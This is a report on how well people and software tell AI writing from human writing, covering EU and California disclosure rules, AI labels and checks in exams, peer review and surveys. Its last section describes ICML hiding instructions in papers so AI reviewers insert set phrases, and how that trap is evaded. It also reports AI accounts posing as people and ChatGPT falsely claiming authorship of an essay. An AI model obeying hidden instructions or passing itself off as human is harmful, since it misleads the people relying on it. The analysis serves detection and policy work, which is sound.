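No published study appears to have linked the growing similarity between human and AI language to people getting worse at telling the two apart. The claim that people are becoming harder to tell from AI because they have picked up its habits is therefore an inference from changes in word use.

The closest evidence is about detection software. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that detectors trained on older human writing wrongly label more human text as AI as language drifts from their training data. Human readers could make the same mistake, but unlike a fixed program, they keep reading new human writing and may adjust.

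The changes in unaided language also look too small to matter much yet. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra use in every 700,000 words. A judge reading a 300-word text would almost never encounter it. The gap between people and AI can be far larger. When Juzek had an AI model complete 100,000 half-sentences from English news, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of its completions and in 16 of the human originals. If people's use of the word rose by half, it would still appear in only 24. "Emphasize" is one of the most extreme words on Juzek's list, however, and convergence in tone or sentence structure could matter more to a reader than any single word. Most research so far has counted words.

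## What does the evidence mean for disclosure rules?

Some disclosure laws require a notice only where people could not recognise AI for themselves. These laws depend on a judgment about how well people can recognise AI, and research gives little support for assuming they do it well. Other laws require labels regardless, which avoids that judgment, but the labels help only if people keep noticing them and form more accurate beliefs as a result.

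### Two legal tests

*Article 50* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is "obvious" to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and how the system is used.

The test draws on EU consumer law, which uses a hypothetical average consumer as the standard for whether a business practice is misleading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how companies should apply the test to AI. They first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it was not designed for, and then consider whether an average member of that audience would realise it is AI. They may leave out the notice only if there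 is "almost no doubt left".

A coding assistant sold only to professional developers passes this test. So does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if every player can see that nobody else is playing. A helpdesk chatbot fails if customers might think a person wrote its replies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "obvious" means.

California's test works the other way round. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, requires operators to give a clear notice when "a reasonable person" using the chatbot "would be misled to believe" that it is human. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, Utah and Maine have similar disclosure requirements.

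The EU and California tests can lead to opposite results when only some users realise that a chatbot is AI. Suppose 70% realise it and 30% take the chatbot for a person. The EU test requires a notice because it is not obvious that the chatbot is AI. In California, the operator could argue that no notice is needed because most users are not misled, so a reasonable person would not be.

California's legislators also considered a simpler rule. A California Legislature analysis describes a version of the bill that would have given every user a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Another analysis by the Legislature, apparently of a later version, includes the condition about misleading a reasonable person. In the final law, the duty is unconditional only for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must tell these users they are talking to AI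 and, by default, remind them every three hours during a continuing conversation.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. Providers must also mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Amendments to the Act gave providers of older systems until 2 December to do this. That deadline has now passed, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Requirements on making watermark detection work across systems are due on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

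Organisations that use AI professionally must themselves label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for non-professional purposes have no such duties. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small firms the limit is the lower of the two.

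A code of practice published in June 2026 gives companies a way to show that they mark and label content properly. It does not cover chatbot notices. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance.

| Rule | Does it depend on what people can tell? | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbot notices | Yes, no notice if "obvious" | August 2026 |
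| EU, deepfake labels | Yes, the content must look authentic | August 2026 |
| EU, labels on public-interest text | No, but reviewed text is exempt | August 2026 |
| EU, machine-readable marks | No | August 2026, or December for older systems |
| California, companion chatbots, users in general | Yes, only if misleading | January 2026 |
| California, companion chatbots, known minors | No | January 2026 |
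| China, labels on AI content | Only in part | September 2025 |

China's labelling measures leave a company less room to argue that its own customers would recognise AI, because they require visible labels on whole categories of content, including chatbot text, synthetic voices and generated faces. They also require hidden labels in each file's metadata. The categories come from an earlier regulation on services that might confuse or mislead the public, so even these rules involve a view of what people can recognise as AI.

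California is still adding rules. In September, the governor signed a set of child-protection bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

### Whose ability sets the standard?

An average is a poor guide when people differ as much as Russell and colleagues' readers did. Four were poor judges and five were experts, so their average describes a fairly good reader, which none of them was. In larger samples, frequent users of AI recognised it slightly better than other people or no better, so a company cannot assume that people will recognise its chatbot because many of them use chatbots. The European Commission similarly reasons that knowing chatbots exist does not mean people recognise one when they meet it.

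The guidelines set a lower standard for recognising AI when the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities. A system open to the general public also can't use the exemption if vulnerable people may use it and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. Taken strictly, this means almost every public chatbot needs a notice. The evidence for singling out older people is mixed, though, since age seems to matter more for images than for text or conversation.

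For deepfakes, the Commission considers the audience that the publisher can foresee, rather than an average person. A video needs a label if it would look authentic to even part of that audience. This suits the evidence better, because a group's average can hide the people most likely to be fooled.

Even a high recognition rate can leave many people mistaken. In an experiment described earlier, 98% of people who saw no label recognised a chatbot. If the same rate held for a service with a million users, 20,000 would be wrong about what they were talking to.

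Companies that rely on the EU exemption have to show that it applies, and a test without human partners, like that one, could mislead them. If people have grown more suspicious, as the members of r/RealOrAI seem to have, more of them will call a company's chatbot AI. A company that tests only its chatbot will then conclude that it has become obvious the chatbot is AI, even though the same people might be just as quick to call the company's human staff AI.

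A test that begins by asking "Is this a person or an AI?" would overstate how obvious a chatbot is to customers, because people with a billing problem are not wondering whether they are talking to a machine. A fairer test would let people deal with either the chatbot or a human employee without warning them about the question, and ask it only afterwards. It would also report results separately for those who know least about AI.

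### Can "obvious" stay fixed as AI improves?

A chatbot can be obviously AI because of the setting or because of how it sounds. Most of the cases that the European Commission accepts as obvious depend on the setting. Developers who open a coding assistant know it is AI, however well it writes.

The Commission also lists writing style, tone of voice and a robotic sound among the things a company may consider, but these are much less stable. A telltale sign such as length can stop working from one model to the next, and in Jones and Bergen's tests the persona instructions alone made GPT-4.5 far better at passing for human. A company could therefore change a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon and make it no longer obvious that users are talking to an AI. The company would have to repeat any assessment based on style after every such change, which would cost far more than displaying the sentence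 "You are talking to an AI."

Settings can also change, though more slowly. As companies replace helpline staff with chatbots, callers may come to expect AI, which would make it more obvious that a chatbot is AI. Callers would also be more likely to doubt that the remaining staff are human, as has already happened to the crisis counsellors whose clients mistook them for AI. The law requires AI to identify itself but doesn't help people who need to prove they are human.

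California's condition, that a reasonable person would be misled, may seldom be met by the products legislators wrote it for. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion already knows that it is AI, so the operator can argue that no reasonable person would be misled. The user may still grow attached to the app over several months, but has no false belief for a notice to correct.

The EU definition of a deepfake covers content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". If people stopped believing any video, fewer fakes would meet this definition, so fewer would have to be labelled. The Commission's guidance makes this reading unlikely, because it considers what audiences expect in particular settings, such as special effects in a film. Still, a rule that depends on what people believe can have odd results when exposure to AI changes those beliefs.

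### What labels do to belief and trust

A label tells people where something came from, but they often treat it as information about whether it is true. One of the best tests of this, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), used a random sample of the British public instead of volunteers from a survey website. The 3,861 participants saw an article, designed to look like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" symbol and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

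The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning more about the policy. It had no clear effect on their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy did not clearly differ between articles that gave one side of the argument and those that gave both.

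The effect is small, and a label at the end probably catches less attention than one at the top. The European Commission gives the start of a text as an example of where to put a label, so European readers may react more strongly than Wang and colleagues' participants. The effect can be much larger for personal messages, as it was for the emails in Zhu and Molnar's experiment.

Readers can have good reason to trust a labelled article less. The text was the same with and without the label, but readers learned something new from the label about how it was made, and chatbots do invent facts. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes research by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. In the EU, this assumption may often be close to the truth. News text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone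 takes editorial responsibility for it, so labels will tend to appear on text that nobody has checked.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who discloses. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. More explanation does not reliably help. In another study, detailed notices about how a news organisation used AI led readers to check sources more, but also reduced their trust and their willingness to subscribe, even though they had said they wanted the detail. The reason given for using AI can make some difference. Li and Lu found that people reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it was used to protect someone's privacy than when the publisher said it was used to save money, but they still trusted the publisher less than when it used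 a photograph.

Labels have had less effect on sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but simply stating that AI was involved barely changed people's intentions to engage with them. Warning that a post may mislead, with or without information about AI, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. In another experiment, the design of an AI label affected how much people trusted the label, but its presence did not clearly change engagement.

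This difference makes sense, because many people don't object to AI content as such. Someone may share an AI-generated picture of a cat whether or not it is labelled. A "made with AI" label applies equally to the cat and to a fabricated explosion. A warning about harm would apply only to the explosion, but somebody has to decide which posts deserve one, and that is harder and more contested than deciding whether AI made an image.

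### What people infer from a missing label

When some posts have labels, the posts without them can start to look genuine. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk also describes. Participants saw true and false claims, some illustrated with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI images had three effects:

- People believed fewer of the false claims that came with AI images.
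- People became more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images.
- People became more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled AI images.

Only the first effect was intended. The other two happened because participants used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although a claim can be true or false whether the picture illustrating it is real or AI-generated.

These labels were at least correct about which images came from AI, but much AI content on social media has no label. For an audit also cited by LeeYouk, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content with standard hidden marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a visible label, and the platforms commonly removed the hidden marks. Among deepfakes that experts had identified in areas of particular risk, only 33% had a label from the platform.

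A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a human made a post. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in a feed are AI-generated and no human post is mistakenly labelled as AI.

| Share of AI posts with a label | AI posts without a label | Share of unlabelled posts that are AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30% |
| 33% | 20 | 22% |
| 61% | 12 | 14% |
| 95% | 1 or 2 | 2% |

At the lowest coverage found in the audit, someone who assumes that every unlabelled post is human will be wrong about more than one in five of those posts. At 95% coverage, that assumption is reasonable. The fakes that escape labelling will then be more convincing, but there will be far fewer of them. If readers believed half of the 30 fakes in an unlabelled feed, they would believe 15. With 95% of those fakes labelled, they would believe only one or two, even if they believed nine-tenths of the unlabelled ones.

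That calculation assumes that fakes meant to deceive are as likely to carry a label as harmless ones. They are probably less likely to, because someone who wants to deceive can take a screenshot, which removes the hidden information, or use software that adds none. Labels could then cover 95% of AI content while missing most of the content that does harm. In that case, labelling the harmless pictures might even make the unlabelled harmful ones look genuine.

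The EU's exemptions also allow some AI content to go unlabelled, including articles that an editor has reviewed and pictures that private individuals generate. People who have heard that labels are now mandatory may not know this. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) could easily suggest that anything without a label was made by a human.

An obvious remedy would be to tell people that labels can be wrong or missing, but little research seems to have tested this. The closest attempt is LeeYouk's experimental news feed, which shows creators' own accounts of how they used AI alongside an automatic detector's verdict, and aims to be open about the detector's errors. The 15 viewers who tried it found the verdicts informative but questioned their reliability. They sometimes approved of a creator's disclosure without trusting what the picture showed,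 which is a sensible distinction. However, with so few viewers and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the warning about errors led them to make it.

Such a warning could also make people doubt genuine posts along with fake ones, as warnings about deepfakes can. A test would need to compare people who see no labels, labels alone, or labels with a note about how many AI posts the labels miss. It would also need to measure belief in both true and false claims, each paired with AI and human images. If the note worked, people would trust unlabelled fakes less without losing much trust in unlabelled true stories.

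### Do people stop noticing labels?

People may learn to ignore a notice they see every day, as they do with cookie banners. The European Commission calls this risk "banner blindness" but cites no evidence about AI notices. It says one prominent notice before the first interaction should usually be enough, but advises companies to add reminders in higher-risk situations, such as companion chatbots, financial or health advice, and conversations with users in distress. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused.

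No published experiment appears to have followed people for weeks to see whether they stop noticing AI labels or chatbot reminders. A label's effect might also fade as people learn about AI writing, even if they still notice the label. In a study by Wang and colleagues, half of the participants read a short text before the article, explaining that AI can write like a person and that news producers increasingly use it. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but the label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had read the text.

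When the study took place in mid-2024, about half of the participants who were asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If a few sentences can weaken a label's effect, two more years of exposure to chatbots may have weakened it further. People may still notice the label but find it less alarming, which would differ from habituation in the usual sense. A weaker effect would not necessarily mean that people trust AI articles more, because the gap between labelled and unlabelled articles also shrinks if they start to doubt the unlabelled ones.

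Researchers would therefore have to measure attention separately from trust. Some people will remember a label that did not exist, as in the chatbot experiment, so asking whether they saw one is not enough. A better test would show people a feed with some labelled posts every day for several weeks and occasionally ask which posts had carried a label. Researchers could then count correct and false memories, as they count hits and false alarms in detection tests. Comparing a label that always looks the same with one that changes colour or position would show whether variety keeps people's attention.

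The three-hour interval between California's reminders may also miss some heavy users. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for seven hours straight should see two reminders. One who talks to it for 20 minutes ten times a day spends more than three hours with it but might see none, depending on what counts as a continuing conversation. Research on detection gives no specific reason to choose three hours. The reminders must also suggest taking a break, and they may do more to interrupt long sessions than to help people tell AI from humans.

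### The case for labels that don't depend on people's ability

The case for always requiring a notice is strongest for chatbots. People are poor at telling AI from humans in live conversation, and without a warning they may never consider the question. The company knows its system is an AI and controls every conversation, so it can notify every user. Adding a one-sentence notice is also easier than testing whether the AI is obvious to users, and the test result may no longer hold after the next update.

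People who see notices they don't need might learn to ignore the ones that matter. A developer, for example, gains nothing from reading that a coding assistant is AI. This is a reason to keep the exemption narrow and based on setting, as the Commission has done, but not to exempt chatbots because they sound artificial. California could remove its condition for adults with little extra burden on operators, who already have to build the notice for minors.

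The case for labels on images, video and text is weaker. Labels can lower trust in true content, make unlabelled falsehoods more believable, and put people who are honest about using AI at a disadvantage. That disadvantage gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout but did not disclose it, fearing that people would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

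Supporters can reply that a mandatory label should reduce this disadvantage, because competitors have to disclose as well. Schilke and Reimann's experiments count against part of this reply, since trust also fell when disclosure was mandatory. But those results concern how people judge someone who discloses, and a creator's decision also depends on what happens to those who don't disclose. Under any rule, creators who disclose are at a disadvantage if others can easily hide their AI use, but hiding it becomes the riskier choice if regulators or platforms usually catch it.

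Hidden marks could help with this because the AI company adds them, so the creator does not have to disclose anything. LeeYouk notes that California also requires some AI companies to put hidden marks in generated images, video and sound. But a mark helps viewers only if the platform keeps it and turns it into something they can see. The AI Act does not require platforms that only host other people's content to label it. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but the Act does not require this either. Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks disappearing on platforms, so requiring platforms to keep and display them would probably do more for viewers than changing the wording of labels.

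Disclosure rules also have to divide work made partly with AI into labelled and unlabelled. A label for every use of AI would cover most of what people write and would soon mean very little. The EU therefore exempts standard editing from its hidden marks, and lets companies make minor changes to an image, such as correcting the colour, without calling it a deepfake. This keeps labels meaningful but makes it less clear what a missing label means. It is probably still better to label fewer things and be clear about what the label leaves out.

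### Labels as a source of feedback

Labels might also help people learn to tell AI from humans, because an ordinary feed doesn't show them whether their guesses are right. Accurate labels would give them this feedback on thousands of posts a year with no extra effort. Those posts would include output from the newest generators, which no training course can keep up with. Someone who relied on an outdated rule, such as expecting AI to sound formal, would keep seeing labelled posts that broke it.

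Patchy labelling would not make this impossible. Take the feed with 30 AI posts in every 100, and suppose platforms label a third of them. A telltale sign appears in 70% of AI posts and 30% of human ones. Among the 90 unlabelled posts, 20 are AI, so the sign appears in about 39%:

(20 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.30) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.39

A reader comparing labelled with unlabelled posts would see the sign in 70% of one group and 39% of the other. This difference is smaller than the true one but still large enough for the reader to learn from.

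A bigger problem is that labelled posts may not resemble the AI posts that people most need to recognise. If honest creators label their work and dishonest ones disguise theirs, readers will learn what the honest creators' AI posts look like. They could then wrongly assume that anything less polished is human. To prevent this, labels would also need to cover disguised content, which depends on hidden marks surviving the disguise.

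The timing of disclosure also matters. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, participants answered before they saw whether they were right. Article 50 requires disclosure no later than a person's first encounter with the content, so people have no reason to guess. They can still learn from labelled examples, but they may not discover their own mistakes. A platform could add an optional quiz on posts that a person had seen with labels the week before, provided it could also confirm that some posts came from humans.

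Feedback does not guarantee better judgement. Members of r/RealOrAI regularly learned the answers, but they became more suspicious without becoming clearly more accurate. Readers of an ordinary feed, where the posts are less difficult, might do better. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a feed with or without accurate labels for a few months, then test both groups on new, unlabelled items. No published study appears to have done this, although the EU's new rules give the question practical importance.

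## Which checks depend on a person noticing AI, and how well do they hold?

Many checks in schools, journals and call centres have no label or notice to identify AI, so they work only if a person suspects it. A teacher has to suspect that a student didn't write an essay, or a clerk has to suspect that a familiar voice is a clone. People in such roles seem to miss most AI when they haven't been warned about it, and usually do little better than chance when they have. Where AI is rare, even very good judges would accuse many honest people.

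### Teachers marking essays

In the summer of 2023, markers at the University of Reading had guidance to check for misconduct by looking for answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, covered material from outside the course, or cited references that didn't support the claims. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly tested whether these markers would notice AI. The researchers entered 63 unedited GPT-4 submissions from 33 fake students in five take-home psychology exams, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students.

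The markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 long essays. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a degree class higher than the students' own work, so undetected cheating can get a student a higher grade as well as credit for knowledge they don't have.

Scarfe and colleagues do not report how many honest students the markers flagged. Some real students had probably used AI too, so nobody could have counted the false alarms exactly. If the markers had wrongly flagged 1% of the real submissions, about 11 of their 15 flags would have been mistakes.

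Some teachers do better than chance when asked to look for AI. The 28 medical educators in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* correctly judged an average of 2.7 out of four texts, compared with two by guessing. But in a study included in Ramos, 60 trainee teachers correctly judged school essays 49.9% of the time.

A false accusation can be hard to answer. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT said yes, and the student had to explain to teachers and school board members why this proved nothing. Another student reported using ChatGPT for three essays without raising suspicion. These are unverified Reddit posts, but the same school could plausibly make both kinds of mistake. Some writers may also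 face more suspicion than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor and an autistic student who were each falsely accused. The student thought her formulaic style resembled AI.

### Why skilled readers can still be unsafe accusers

The researchers' AI wrote about 5% of the submissions in the Reading exams. Suppose AI wrote the same share of 1,000 essays at a school, and the teachers there have the hit and false-alarm rates that Russell and colleagues measured in their first batch of articles.

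| | Readers who don't write with AI | Readers who often do |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| AI essays caught, out of 50 | 28 | 46 |
| Human essays wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 491 | 38 |
| Share of accusations that are right | about 5.5% | about 55% |

The last figure for the frequent users comes from dividing correct accusations by all accusations:

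(0.05 × 0.927) ÷ (0.05 × 0.927 + 0.95 × 0.040) ≈ 0.55

Accusations by the weaker readers are hardly more accurate than picking names at random, which would be right 5% of the time. The skilled readers seldom misjudge a human essay, but because there are 19 human essays for every AI one, they make almost as many false accusations as correct ones. If half the essays were AI-written, 96% of their accusations would be right, so an excellent score on a balanced test is weak evidence that it is safe to act on someone's suspicions.

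For 95% of their accusations to be right, the skilled readers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, or one human essay in 390. None of the five experts has shown a rate close to that. At their average rates across all five batches, the share of their accusations that would be right ranges from 28% for reader 2 to 79% for reader 5.

### Journal and conference reviewers

Editors and reviewers may need to notice that AI wrote a manuscript. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five researchers in healthcare simulation to sort introductions from their own field into five categories, from entirely human to entirely AI. The five researchers were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They judged 13 of 30 human introductions to be entirely AI-written, but only three of the 30 that really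 were. Five people cannot represent all reviewers, but knowing the subject clearly didn't make these five accurate.

Authors may need to notice when AI wrote a review of their paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference. The detection company Pangram had labelled 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. In nearly 160,000 comments by authors, the researchers found only 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those 58 reviews as AI.

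Random accusations would have matched Pangram's labels about 21% of the time, so these authors had good grounds. Many cited evidence others could check, such as nonexistent references, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. The eight accusations that Pangram's labels did not support were vague. Waiting for hard evidence seems to make accusations much safer, but it leaves nearly all the AI reviews unchallenged. Some authors probably kept their suspicions to themselves, since complaining about a reviewer can feel risky.

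If nobody notices that AI wrote a review, the decision on a paper may depend on an opinion no expert formed. In Baumann and colleagues' data, scores from AI reviews predicted the conference's final decisions less well than scores from human reviews. A false accusation can ruin a volunteer reviewer's reputation, and if the conference punishes offenders by rejecting their own papers, the reviewer can lose a paper too.

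AI is not rare in peer review. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI's share of reviews at *Nature Communications* was about 12% in 2025. At ICLR, the share was 21%. If a reader there judged reviews as accurately as the frequent users judged magazine articles, 86% of the reader's accusations of AI use would be correct.

### Admissions readers

Admissions readers have to notice when an applicant didn't write their own personal statement. The 17 medical school readers in Ramos's review were right about whether an essay was written by AI 56% of the time. They tended to assume that the better essays were human, but according to *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025), they gave the AI essays a higher average quality score, 5.02 out of 7 compared with 4.67 for the human essays.

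Ramos reports that two raters for a physical therapy programme did far better, with 97% and 99% accuracy. Like Russell and colleagues' experts, they show that some people can detect AI well, but a sample of two is too small to establish how common the ability is.

When readers miss AI use, the applicant who used it gains an advantage, possibly at the expense of someone who didn't. Wrongly suspecting an applicant may be worse for the individual, because a rejected applicant may never learn of the suspicion and so cannot answer it. Ramos suggests valuing statements only for facts about an applicant's experience and conduct that the school can verify. It would then matter much less who wrote a statement and whether readers could tell.

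### Survey researchers

Researchers who run paid online surveys need to notice answers that come from a chatbot, or they will report a model's opinions as the public's. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy while recording their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. They had no independent proof of who had used AI, so both figures are estimates.

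How often a researcher's accusations are right depends on how many answers come from AI. A researcher who detected AI as accurately as the frequent users would be right in about 55% of accusations if 5% of answers came from AI, and in 99% if 80% did. Researchers would probably be less accurate in practice, because survey answers are much shorter than the magazine articles the frequent users judged.

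Some researchers worry more about AI agents that complete whole surveys alone. Westwood built one and concluded that a coherent answer is no longer good evidence of a human respondent, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis that found no such infiltration yet. Prolific employees co-wrote both replies, and the company has an interest in the answer, though an outside expert called the second analysis rigorous. Xu and Malkin also found no agents among their respondents, but they collected their data in mid-2025, before such tools were widely available.

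Researchers can also mistake people for machines. Litman reports in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Excluding people who lie about where they live may be justified, but a researcher who treats odd English as a sign of AI will also exclude honest respondents.

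### Online moderators and staff who verify callers

Moderators have to notice AI accounts or images among thousands of ordinary posts. Research described by Elmas found that they often lack reliable software and depend on their community's rules of thumb and slow manual review. A study of 140 Reddit communities about art found cases where people suspected AI use but no one could verify it. Neither finding measures how often moderators are right. When moderators miss AI accounts posing as people, those accounts can argue with real users for months, as happened in the University of Zurich's secret experiment. False accusations can also drive honest artists out of a community.

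No published study appears to have tested the staff who verify callers. In the closest evidence from Ramos's review, 21 security professionals judged phishing-related content in several media and were right 57% of the time. Ordinary listeners do somewhat better with cloned voices, but not well enough for this job. If a clerk correctly identifies 75% of both cloned and real voices, and one caller in 1,000 uses a clone, the clerk would suspect about 250 honest customers in every 1,000 calls and could lock them out of their accounts. The clerk would still have a one-in-four chance of missing the fraudster, who could then empty a customer's account.

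### Pooling several judges

A vote can remove many individual mistakes. The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' five experts produced no false accusations on 150 human articles. But 150 articles are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 2%. If the rate were 2% and AI wrote 5% of essays, only about 72% of the group's accusations would be right.

Taking a majority vote helps little when the readers have little skill. If five readers with the weaker group's rates judged independently, their majority would catch 62% of AI essays and wrongly flag 53% of human ones. Fewer than 6% of the essays they flagged would be AI-written. Real readers also share misconceptions, such as taking a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so when they agree, they may be making the same mistake.

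Results from r/RealOrAI are also mixed. Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, slightly less often than if they had called everything real. Elmas also grouped the posts by how many of these comments they had.

| Comments with reasons | Posts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92 | 65% |
| Two that agree | 26 | 65% |
| Three | 20 | 45% |
| Four or more | 27 | 85% |

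The 85% is encouraging, but it comes from only 27 posts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. Posts that attract many explanations may also have clearer clues, so the extra judges may not be the reason the figure is high.

A community can also help without averaging opinions, because one member who finds the original source can settle the matter for everyone. About 21% of the bot's discussion summaries mentioned evidence of an item's origin, compared with 4% of individual comments. Most of the summaries came from posts where the poster wanted help, so nobody had a reason to avoid looking up the answer.

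### Selecting and retraining skilled people

An organisation could test how well its staff recognise AI content and let only the top scorers judge suspected cases. It would have to retest them with each important new generator, since one of Russell and colleagues' experts went from near-perfect to useless when the model changed. Training like Dawel and colleagues' might produce more good judges, but those judges would also need retesting.

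Showing that a reader raises few enough false alarms would take a very long test. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.26%, an employer would need the reader to judge about 1,150 human texts without a mistake. At the $2 per text that Russell and colleagues paid, each test would cost $2,300 per reader. Having five experts vote on every essay would cost $10 an essay, which may be reasonable for a few serious disputes, but few schools could afford it for routine marking.

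### Automatic detectors

Software can read far more text than people can, and the best detectors perform very well in some tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on most short passages and on text that another program had disguised. The other three were less reliable.

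Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding what share of human-written texts a detector may wrongly flag as AI, then setting its cut-off to stay within that limit, which they call a policy cap. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% while still catching most AI text. Even at that cap, if 5% of essays are AI-written, a detector that caught all of them would be right in only about 91% of its accusations. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, aims to wrongly flag less than 1% of human-written texts, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. At 1%, with the same share of AI-written essays, at most 84% of accusations would be right. Turnitin recommends treating a result as the start of a conversation with the student.

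Error rates also depend heavily on the tool and the writer. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a small study of older detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. By contrast, HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments with no false alarms. A university therefore needs results for its own students and tool, not just a general accuracy figure.

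Detectors do worst when a person supplies the ideas and AI supplies the wording. *PeerReveal* (2026) tested whether detectors could tell reviews with AI-generated judgements from reviews written by people, some of which AI had then reworded. Each detector was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of the human judgements. A specially trained version of RoBERTa, an older language model, caught 73% of the AI reviews. EditLens, the Pangram model behind the ICLR labels, caught 0.1%, probably because it responds to AI wording regardless of who had the ideas. Some of the ICLR reviews labelled as fully AI may therefore contain a human reviewer's opinions.

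*Sem-Detect* (2026) tries to solve this by comparing the points that reviews make, because AI reviews of the same paper tend to make similar ones. In its own tests, it misclassified fewer than 3.5% of human reviews that AI had polished. On *PeerReveal*'s material, however, it caught at most 27% of AI reviews at the 1% limit. Detectors, like people, can do worse on unfamiliar material.

### Records of origin

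A hidden mark, or a signed record of how someone made a file (a content credential), can identify an AI image without anyone having to notice anything about it. Such marks can get lost on platforms, and attackers can also remove or forge them. Elmas cites research in which attackers who knew how a marking system worked could do so more than 80% of the time. A forged mark could make a real photograph look fake.

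Records may be more useful for clearing honest people than for catching dishonest ones. A photographer can show an accuser the camera's original file, and a student can show a history of drafts. Neither is conclusive. A determined cheat can, for instance, retype a chatbot's essay slowly. A missing record doesn't prove cheating either, since text pasted into a survey may come from a chatbot or from the respondent's own notes.

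### Procedures that do not rely on noticing

The organisers of ICML, another large AI conference, caught reviewers using AI without judging anyone's style. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. In each submitted paper, they hid instructions that a person reading it would not see, telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

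The method detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. False accusations should be extremely rare, but the method can easily miss AI use. A reviewer could find and remove the instructions or rewrite the AI's text, and some models did not follow the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless offenders.

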